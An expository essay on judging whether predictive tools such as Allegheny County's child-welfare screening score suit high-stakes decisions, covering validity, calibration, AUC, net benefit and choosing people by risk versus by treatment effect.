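# Judging whether a predictive tool suits a consequential decision, and what value alignment methods miss

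## What predictive tools are and why their use is disputed

A predictive tool is a model that uses existing records to estimate an unknown, usually future, outcome for a person. An institution uses the estimate to make or inform a decision about that person. Judges in the United States consult such tools when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use these tools before trial. Hospitals use predictive tools to find patients who may be developing sepsis, and universities use them to find students who may drop out.

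In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term "predictive optimization" for basing decisions about individuals on machine learning predictions about them. They gathered 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight closely. They think any such tool should be considered illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. Other researchers, including several economists, think governments give these tools too little attention.

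### The hotline and its score

One of the eight tools belongs to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. The county takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect from teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours. State law requires it to investigate every report alleging abuse as the statute defines it. For the rest, mostly reports of neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or screen it out. These discretionary reports make up about 82% of the total (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2024). Between 2010 and 2019, screeners sent 44% of discretionary reports for investigation, and the authorities removed a child from home within three months in 5.4% of all discretionary reports (Rittenhouse,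 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026).

Since August 2016, the screener has also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built for the county. The tool scores each child in the household from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score. Each score reflects the estimated risk that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years.

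For the highest and lowest scores, the screener sees a notice instead of a number. Under the rules in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol", and the software sets the default to investigation. A score of 12 or below in a household where every child is at least seven sets the default to screening out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it should affect who gets a visit but not directly influence what happens afterwards.

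The tool is still in use. In October 2026 the county's public page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense, and Rittenhouse and colleagues name Version 3, from July 2019, as the latest model. The same page describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". This description is looser than it looks, because the developers trained the model to predict court-ordered removal. Removal is the target, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. It serves as a proxy for the construct, harm to a child, which the county cares about but often cannot observe. A proxy is a stand-in that matches the construct only in part.

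### How records become a score

In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Version 2 of the tool. Most predictive tools are built in much the same way. They started with 82,211 past entries, each representing one child on one report, from April 2010 to July 2014. They kept the 45,801 that had led to an investigation and noted for each whether the child went into care outside the home within two years. They attached to each entry 451 facts about the child, the family, the allegation and the alleged perpetrator, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, and the tool does not use race as a predictor.

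Training means finding the weights on those facts that best reproduce the known outcomes. The developers used LASSO, a method that drops facts that add little to the forecast, and it kept 126. They trained the model on about 70% of the entries and held back the rest to test it on families it had not been fitted to. They then ranked entries by predicted risk and divided the ranking into twenty equal bands, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5% with the highest predicted risk. The county treats a case differently if its score is above a threshold. Data alone cannot determine where to set that threshold, because moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases another.

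Three terms come up whenever anyone reports how well such a model works, and twenty invented children are enough to explain them.

| Predicted risk of removal | Children | Later removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| All | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group in which the outcome occurs, here 25%. The model has good calibration because in each row the predicted risk equals the share of children later removed. AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the share of pairs, each with one removed child and one other child, in which the removed child has the higher predicted risk, counting a tie as half. There are 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs. Each of the three removed children at 60% outranks 13 of the others and ties with 2, which gives 14 points. The removed child at 20% gets 11 points and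 the one at 10% gets 4.5. The total is 57.5 out of 75, an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model can do well on AUC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Halving every prediction in the table leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the model now understates everyone's risk. Predicting 25% for all twenty children gives perfect calibration, but the AUC falls to 0.5 and the model is useless for choosing between them. The number of missed removals and unnecessary investigations also depends on the threshold for flagging a child. Flagging only the children at 60% picks out five, of whom three are later removed, and misses two others who are removed. Flagging everyone at 20% or above catches four of the five children who are later removed, but six families are investigated without a later removal instead of two.

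Version 2 of the Allegheny model had an AUC of 0.76 on cases held back for testing. About 55% of the children who scored 20 went into care within two years. The high-risk rule flagged 24% of investigated reports. Of those, 48% ended in a placement, so about half of the flagged families did not lose a child within the two years. The flagged reports made up 54% of all reports that ended in a placement, so nearly half of the placements came from reports that were not flagged. Together, these figures imply that roughly 21% of investigated reports ended in a placement.

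### The case for statistical prediction

Whether those numbers are good depends partly on how well people predict without them. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this question in a 1954 book. In 1989, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reaffirmed in *Science* that statistical rules forecast human outcomes as well as trained experts, and often better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, compares two ways of using the same sort of information about a person, such as test results or life history. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, combines it. Across 136 studies on a wide range of outcomes, the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior.

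The advantage is smaller than that record suggests. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half, the two were close or the experts did better. Still, a formula that usually does about as well as experts, and often better, is attractive when it costs almost nothing to run. These studies compare only the accuracy of forecasts, though, and a better forecast is useful only if the decision depends on it.

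Evidence from child welfare also counts against unaided judgement. Before 2016, screeners in Allegheny County could look up the county's records on everyone named in a report, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them and never learned what became of the families they had screened in or out. Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. The department measured risk by applying the tool's own score retrospectively, so the comparison partly assumes what it is supposed to show. The evidence on bias does not depend on the score in this way. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool was introduced, screeners were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to screen in reports involving Black children than reports involving white children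 with the same potential for future maltreatment. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but others have found similar unwarranted gaps in Michigan and in national data.

Many other agencies use a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. In California, researchers compared the 7% of children whom a model like Allegheny's rated riskiest with an equally large group that the state's checklist rated riskiest. Later, 74.9% of the model's group entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of the checklist's group, and 33.0% had a substantiated allegation of abuse, compared with 12.8%.

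The most ambitious version of the case comes from economics, where decisions that hinge on a forecast go by the name of "prediction policy problems". Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated what governments get for their money from four tools, using a measure called the marginal value of public funds:

MVPF = ΔW / (ΔE − ΔC)

ΔW is the benefit to the people affected, ΔE is the cost of building and running the tool, and ΔC is what the government saves by using it. If a policy benefits people and saves more than it costs, the denominator is negative and economists count the ratio as infinite. All four tools had infinite ratios.

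Ludwig and colleagues' main example is pretrial release in New York City. Judges there jail about 10% of defendants who pose almost no risk, and release nearly half of some groups whose chance of missing court or being arrested again is as high as four in five. An earlier simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut detentions by up to 40% with no rise in crime or missed court dates. Ludwig and colleagues assumed judges using a tool would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or 1,000 fewer detentions a year. At a marginal cost of $34,500 per jail stay, the city would save $34.5 million. They put the cost of the tool at $4 million, above the $2.7 million in press reports, and assumed the city would have to rebuild it every year. The defendants who go home would gain another $3.2 million in freedom and earnings.

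The infinite score is a product of the formula, as Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge, and about 15% of the 130 conventional policies in the database they used also score infinity. The underlying net saving of about $30 million a year would be impressive by any measure, but it depends on how judges respond, and the formal evaluation was unfinished when they wrote. Of the other three cases, workplace safety inspections and heart attack testing rest on estimates of what would happen if inspectors or doctors followed the algorithm. Only the fourth, placing college students in the right level of course, draws on a randomised trial. Ludwig and colleagues therefore call for more research and development, but do not recommend that governments roll such tools out.

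They also limit their argument to algorithms that are "carefully constructed, properly aligned with the objectives of policymakers", and they accept that a badly designed algorithm, or one used for the wrong purpose, can do disastrous harm. Someone judging a proposed tool therefore needs a way to tell whether it is well designed and suited to its purpose.

### Why critics put validity first

Child welfare agencies in at least 26 states had considered such tools and at least 11 had deployed them, according to an American Civil Liberties Union count in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Carnegie Mellon University research found that the Allegheny tool, in its first years, flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations, according to an Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2022). The Pulitzer Center noted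 that families and their lawyers could not find out the families' scores. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that the US Justice Department had begun looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, objected to predictors that place a family under permanent suspicion. Version 2 used such predictors, including whether the alleged perpetrator had ever been in the county jail.

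Most of these complaints are about fairness, transparency or accountability, and a large literature offers methods for addressing them. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston, Kawakami and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon argue that an earlier question is often overlooked. They think anyone who wants to justify using a tool for a high-stakes decision must account for at least three things.

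- Validity: the model predicts what its designers say it predicts, with acceptable accuracy, in the setting where people will use it.
- Value alignment: the goals and behaviour of the system comply with the collective values of the people it affects and the people who work with it.
- Reliability: results stay stable across times, users and conditions, including after a change in policy or population.

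"Value alignment" here covers fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability in decision tools, along with properties such as simplicity that help achieve them. People also commonly use the phrase for the effort to make language models behave as people intend.

Coston and colleagues reviewed checklists, documentation templates, audit procedures and software kits, and found that nearly all of them concerned values. Officials using the British government's Data Ethics Framework, for example, assess their own transparency, fairness and accountability, but the framework does not cover proxy outcomes. The researchers knew of no tool or process built around validity. They do credit earlier research on measurement error and on how analysts formulate problems, so the gap they describe is mainly a lack of instruments that a public agency could readily use.

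Re-arrest, the usual target for models meant to predict crime, best illustrates why they treat validity as a prerequisite. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 20 of every 100 released defendants commit a new offence, and that police arrest 10 of the 20 in the first and 16 in the second. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would have an error rate of zero in both neighbourhoods, so it would pass a fairness audit that compared error rates. Measured against offending, it would miss half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a fifth in the second. It would also rate the second as 60% riskier, although both have the same rate of offending. Even with correct arithmetic, the audit would miss these errors because it checks predictions against arrests rather than the crimes the court wants to know about.

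One can object that these checks don't follow a strict order. Someone has to make a value judgment about what counts as harm to a child before anyone can ask whether removal from the home is a good measure of it. Coston and colleagues concede that their categories are "intimately connected, rather than mutually exclusive". Reliability and validity also overlap, since a highly unreliable measure cannot be valid. But there is still a practical reason to check validity early. If a county finds out late that it has been predicting the wrong outcome, it has to repeat its fairness audit, because all the error rates in the audit were for that outcome.

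## Why accuracy does not show that a tool suits its task

A model can predict exactly what its designers say it predicts and still be no help with the decision. Whether it helps also depends on what the decision maker wants to achieve, who uses the model and what they would do without it. A tool suits its task if using it serves the decision's purpose better than the available alternatives would.

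### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have developed a version of this idea, often for climate and environmental models. Scientists usually know from the start that such a model is partly false, because it simplifies or omits known processes. A close match with past observations therefore can't show that the model is true, and it may be a poor guide to how well the model will answer a new question. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

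Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that time achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way, in those circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surges, the rise in sea level along the coast when a hurricane is near. The model is adequate for a type of use if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual method in normal conditions, are very likely to predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. A vendor's success story shows only that a tool worked once, so an agency that will use the tool on thousands of people needs further evidence that it will keep working.

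On this view, a model has to suit its user, the method and circumstances of use, and the goal, as well as match the world. A set of equations can be very accurate but too complicated for the people who need an explanation to find one in it, and making the equations more accurate would not help. Whether a model is suitable also depends on the question. According to the conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other quantities.

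Parker also separates the practical aim from the model's role in achieving it. In a study of the Rhine delta, the aim was flood protection and a supply of fresh water, and the model was used to predict roughly what different policies would do. Allegheny County's aim is to protect children, and its model ranks them by their risk of removal. The AUC of 0.76 is good evidence about the ranking but at most indirect evidence about protection, which also depends on what screeners do with the score and what investigators do for the family.

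On Parker's view, an excellent model would count as inadequate if its users were careless. One might object that this blames the model for other people's mistakes. Parker replies that the model would be inadequate only for those users, and that people often need to know whether a model will do the job under the conditions they have. The best remedy may be to change the method rather than the model. Parker's reply seems right for a public agency, which has to use the tool with the staff and records it has.

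### Systems that people presume to work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to presume that deployed AI systems work, and then move on to whether they are fair or explainable. The paper cites a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised. It adds that audits of hiring tools mostly check that selection rates for protected groups are high enough, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions.

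Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four kinds.

- Impossible tasks: In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer "criminality" from a person's face, although nothing plausibly connects the two. Predicting where crime will happen is impossible for a more practical reason, because nobody has accurate records of when and where crimes occur.
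- Engineering failures: A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam in the UK. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later put the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%.
- Failures after deployment: Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches much more likely.
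- Communication failures: Amazon promoted its facial recognition service to police with the match threshold at 80% or 85% confidence. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran it at the default setting, it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. Amazon then responded that police should use 95% or 99%.

The Las Vegas case shows why Parker includes the user and the method. The same software might do well with good photographs, and a test on good photographs would not have revealed the problem.

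Raji and colleagues write that deployed AI systems often do not work, but a collection of failures can't show how often. It does show that systems fail in many different ways, several of which a developer's accuracy figure would miss. They also admit that claims that a task is impossible sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and may need other evidence of failure to support them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted their classification of failures in a section on general-purpose AI.

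### From accuracy to net benefit

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, and in 100 of them the outcome it wants to prevent will occur. A tool flags 150 cases and is right about 60 of them. It raises 90 false alarms, misses 40 cases and correctly leaves 810 unflagged, so it is right about 870 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 87%. A useless rule that flags no cases is right about 900, an accuracy of 90%.

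The same thing happens with real tools. In testing, slightly more than half of the flags from Allegheny County's high-risk rule were wrong. Any rule with more wrong flags than right ones is less accurate than flagging nobody, so on accuracy alone, the county would do better to treat every report as low risk.

Accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a miss. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that a court that chose a tool for its accuracy would be treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

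Like accuracy, AUC ignores the consequences of errors, so it doesn't show that a tool suits its task either. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues say that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful. They still want researchers to report AUC and calibration, along with a measure that accounts for these consequences.

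The measure they suggest is net benefit, which comes from decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, devised for medical predictions. It starts with p, the lowest risk at which the decision maker would want to act. If there are n cases,

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

The last term sets how much a false positive counts relative to a true positive. Suppose 20% is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would operate. Out of 100 patients at that risk, 20 have the disease and 80 do not. The doctor is undecided at this threshold, so the good done by operating on the 20 must equal the harm done by operating on the 80. Each false positive therefore does a quarter as much harm as a true positive does good, which matches the formula's 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

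For the tool above, net benefit at 20% is 0.060 − 0.090 × 0.25 = 0.0375, equivalent to finding 37.5 true cases per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores 0, and flagging everybody scores 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125, because the 900 false alarms outweigh the 100 cases found.

| Threshold risk (p) | False alarms worth one true positive | Tool | Flag everybody | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
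| 4% | 24 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.0375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.000 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.030 | −0.800 | 0 |

The table assumes that the tool flags the same 150 cases whatever the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, say that a model must beat both flagging everybody and flagging nobody before anyone uses it. This one does so for thresholds between about 5% and 40%. Below that range, misses matter so much that the agency should act on every case, and above it the agency should act on none. At 50%, the tool's net benefit is 0.03 lower than that of flagging nobody, which matches the gap between their accuracies of 87% and 90%. The gaps match because comparing accuracy is the same as comparing net benefit when a false alarm does as much harm as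 a true positive does good.

Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model's AUC was 0.91. At the 10% threshold it flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of about 0.43. At this threshold, that small difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing a cancer.

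ADNEX also underestimated the risks in this group, which had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, the model caught more of the cancers at the 10% threshold but also raised more false alarms. Its accuracy fell because the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra cancers caught, even though the purpose of a threshold as low as 10% is to catch more cancers at the expense of more false alarms.

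### What net benefit leaves out

Net benefit is a better guide than accuracy, but it counts a flagged case as a true positive whenever the recorded outcome occurs, even if that outcome isn't the one the decision is meant to prevent. If a county wants to prevent harm but its records show removals, a net benefit of 0.0375 measures success at predicting removals.

The formula doesn't test whether acting helps, either. The effect of acting enters only through the threshold, which someone has to choose. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so 10% is the lowest sensible threshold. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. If the drug did nothing, no threshold would justify prescribing it, but anyone who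 entered 10% could still calculate a substantial net benefit for the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) found that acting on predictions can even make patients worse off while the model still predicts well.

Because net benefit is a total, it also doesn't show who is harmed by the errors. The 90 false alarms count the same whether they are spread across a city or all fall on one neighbourhood. In medicine, the patient stands to suffer from both kinds of error and can discuss the threshold with the doctor. A family reported to a child abuse hotline has no say in the threshold, which the agency sets, but an unnecessary investigation harms the parents and children.

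People affected by a decision may also be owed reasons for it. In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Raji and colleagues recount that when some of them had their assistance suddenly cut, the state refused to explain the calculation because it was a trade secret. Officials who heard appeals felt that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". A lawsuit eventually forced the state to disclose the formula, and the disclosure showed that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data. A more accurate formula would have made fewer mistakes, but a person who lost care because of one would still have had no way to contest it.

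### Whether anyone can test fit

Accuracy has an advantage over "fit" because two teams with the same data can calculate it, get the same number and compare their models. People judging fit can define it to suit themselves.

Raji and colleagues struggled to define what it means for a system to work. "Fitness for a product's intended use" is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible. A system could also meet its vendor's claims without solving the problem, because the vendor may have promised too little. A definition based on meeting everyone's expectations would include nearly every ethical complaint. The researchers listed kinds of failure instead of choosing a definition. They also argue that, although people can dispute what counts as accurate, claims about performance are often easier to measure and therefore hard to dismiss.

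Parker suggests that evaluators who can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose can ask whether it is adequate for an easier one, such as showing what might happen instead of what will. That is sensible in climate science, but a vendor could use the same advice to replace "reduces harm to children" with "gives screeners something to consider", which almost any tool could achieve.

Opponents of a tool can also keep raising the standard it must meet. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, draw on fifteen years of applied machine learning in government and public policy. They warn that unless someone states what the tool has to beat, critics can go on demanding a "sufficiently good" model and never accept one. They argue that the tool should be compared with what the organisation does now, including its informal habits and biases.

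Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for a purpose may not be a good way to evaluate data when the people who produce it are separate from the people who use it. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but public agencies are often in a similar position. People doing other jobs produced the jail and health records used in the Allegheny model. This makes the records harder to judge in isolation, but an evaluator can still ask whether the finished tool improves the county's decisions.

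The charge that fit is vague is therefore fair, but accuracy avoids it only by treating a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed case, which few people would defend in child protection or criminal justice. A better answer is to define fit before the test by stating the tool's purpose, the alternative it will be compared with and the measured result that will decide whether it fits. A county might say that its tool should reduce the number of children who go to hospital with injuries in the year after a screener dismisses a report, without increasing the number of investigations. The alternative could be the same screeners using the same records without a score. The deciding result would be the difference in hospital admissions, preferably measured in a field trial, and a tool with a high AUC could still fail that test.

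Vickers and colleagues apply the same discipline to net benefit. Investigators should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds and then check whether the model does best across it. Some instead find the range where the model looks good and then recommend that range to patients.

De Unánue and Sobrino describe a project to reduce pretrial detention in which researchers compared their model with a specific alternative, the rule that court services already used to prioritise people. The researchers reported that the model would produce a smaller and more equitable jail population. Such comparisons are less common than they could be, partly because the agency must first describe its current practice. De Unánue and Sobrino say many organisations resist doing this because the description is often embarrassing.

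## Describe the decision and ask whether a forecast would settle it

Before anyone assesses a model, the agency should write down who makes the decision, which actions they can choose between, what they want to achieve and what limits them. Liu and colleagues recommend discussing this with the people who have a stake in the result before looking at any data. An agency with plenty of records can be tempted to start by training a model on whatever outcome the records contain, then use it if it proves accurate.

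| | Child abuse hotline | Jail before trial | Supervised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Call screener, with a supervisor | Judge | Judge |
| Actions | Investigate or screen out | Jail or release | Release with or without supervision |
| Aim | Protect children from harm | Get defendants to court and prevent crime | Get defendants to court and prevent crime |
| Limit | Investigators' time | Presumption of innocence | Places on the programme and the burden on defendants |

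The last two columns look alike, and courts use the same forecasts for both. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, scores a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime. According to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation, ranging from the least to the most restrictive form of release. Local policy goals, laws and resources usually shape the grid.

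But the two decisions need different information. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date. Supervised release can mean anything from an ankle monitor to meetings with a counsellor, and the evidence on whether it works is mixed. A judge who knew for certain that a defendant would flee if released without supervision would know that jail would prevent it, but not whether an ankle monitor would.

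One simple test is whether the decision maker would know what to do if the forecast were perfect. If not, a more accurate model won't be enough to settle the decision.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a forecast is enough for many policy decisions. They imagine one policymaker in a drought deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, and another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is, because an umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows it keeps people dry.

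In their notation, X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. It depends on Y, so estimating it requires a forecast. ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal research. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the forecast matters. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because the dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain.

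Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Each year, about 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, have one of these operations. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 and tested it on the rest. The model used 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

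Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, but about 24% of the riskiest tenth did. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated giving those patients' operations to other eligible people at medium risk. This change would spare Medicare 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people more likely to benefit, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

Wang and colleagues reply that real umbrella cases are rare. They say they found no problem in their analysis where one could identify the best intervention without causal modelling. In the surgery example, they object that the model predicts who will die, not who will benefit. A patient who survives the year may still have severe complications, and patients recover at different speeds, so a single twelve-month cut-off doesn't suit everyone. Patients also differ in how much they value the surgery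 and how much risk they will accept, and the model accounts for neither. About four people would lose an operation for every futile one avoided.

This objection is mostly about the payoff, π, in the formula. Kleinberg and colleagues treat π as known, which it is for an umbrella, but the payoff from a new hip varies from patient to patient. They considered whether the riskiest patients might also have the most to gain, and found that visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. That is some evidence that the riskiest patients had symptoms similar to other patients', but it doesn't measure how much surgery would have helped them.

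The strength of the objection depends on how many operations Medicare would reassign. Wang and colleagues accept that it is weaker if the model is used only for the riskiest 1% of patients. Kleinberg and colleagues' figures imply that, in that case, about 1.5 people who would have lived would lose an operation for each futile one avoided, instead of four. A doctor could reasonably use such a forecast to start a conversation with a patient, but it's a poor basis for refusing surgery to a tenth of patients.

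Much of the remaining disagreement is about which actions to consider. If a judge can only jail or release a defendant, a forecast of whether the defendant will miss court helps a great deal. Wang and colleagues point to research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances. Once reminders are an option, the judge also needs to know which defendants would respond to one.

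*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg and several colleagues, makes a strong case for prediction in bail decisions. It estimates that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime while reducing the percentage of African American and Hispanic people in jail. But the researchers say such gains require being clear about how predictions lead to decisions and what the payoffs are.

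Liu and colleagues suggest another decision that may resemble choosing whether to carry an umbrella. Researchers in Los Angeles County have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that the county can offer those people a sizeable cash subsidy. If the subsidy prevents homelessness for almost anyone about to lose their home, the county only needs a forecast of who those people are. But someone first has to establish that the subsidy is that effective.

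### Choosing by risk and choosing by effect

When an agency has more people than places, it needs a rule for choosing whom to help. Let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Y(0) is the value Y would take for a person without help, and Y(1) is the value with help. X is what the agency knows about the person, and E[...|X] means the average among people with the same X.

- Baseline risk is E[Y(0)|X], the chance of the bad outcome if nothing is done. An agency that chooses by risk helps the people for whom this is highest.
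- The treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], the change that the help makes. An agency that chooses by effect helps the people whose risk would fall the most.

Suppose a programme has 100 places and two groups of 100 people want them. The programme lowers the risk from 60% to 55% in group A and from 30% to 15% in group B.

| Who gets the 100 places | Bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|
| Group A (highest risk) | 5 |
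| Half of each group, by lottery | 10 |
| Group B (largest effect) | 15 |

Selecting people by a perfectly accurate score of baseline risk would give every place to group A. This would prevent a third as many bad outcomes as selecting by effect and half as many as a lottery, and no improvement in accuracy could change that.

The two rules agree when help cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. If help halved the risk in both groups, it would prevent 30 bad outcomes in group A and 15 in group B, and choosing by risk would be right. The drug that Vickers and colleagues imagined, which cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, works this way. An agency that chooses by risk to prevent as much harm as possible assumes something similar about its own programme, and should ask for evidence of it.

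Allegheny County's score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home after an investigation. If investigation counts as the treatment, this is E[Y(1)|X], which is neither baseline risk nor a treatment effect. The score is relevant to the choice, because a screener who knew that an investigation would end in removal would have good reason to order one. But it doesn't measure how much safer an investigation would make the child. Wang and colleagues add that a child may score highly because of poverty or abuse. Material help could relieve the poverty, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

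### Evidence from student aid, unemployment and supervised release

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) compared the two rules in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, using a field experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York City. US students have to renew their application for federal financial aid each year, and many miss the priority deadline in June. In 2017, the City University of New York and the behavioural research organisation ideas42 randomly assigned half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed to receive extra texts and emails. The rest received only the usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%, and a second round in 2018 raised it from 38% to 50%.

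Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half the students. Because reminders had gone out at random, they could take the kind of students each rule for choosing that half would have picked, and compare those who were reminded with those who weren't. They built each rule on one part of the data and tested it on another.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full benefit achieved |
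|---|---|
| Students least likely to file without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | About 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, as estimated from their chance of filing | About 75% |

A causal forest is a machine learning method that looks for groups in which the treatment has different effects. Reminding the students least likely to file, which is the usual way of targeting by risk, did worse than a lottery, but reminding those most likely to file worked well. Athey and colleagues think that a text message can prompt a student who is already close to filing but does little for one who is far from it. The same forecasts produced a bad rule or a good one depending on which end of the ranking came first, and only the experiment showed which end that was.

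The practical loss here would be small because reminders are cheap. Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone from filing, so the university could send them to everybody. The result is a warning for programmes with expensive places, such as tutoring, although stronger help might work differently, and Athey and colleagues expect the relationship between risk and effect to vary from case to case.

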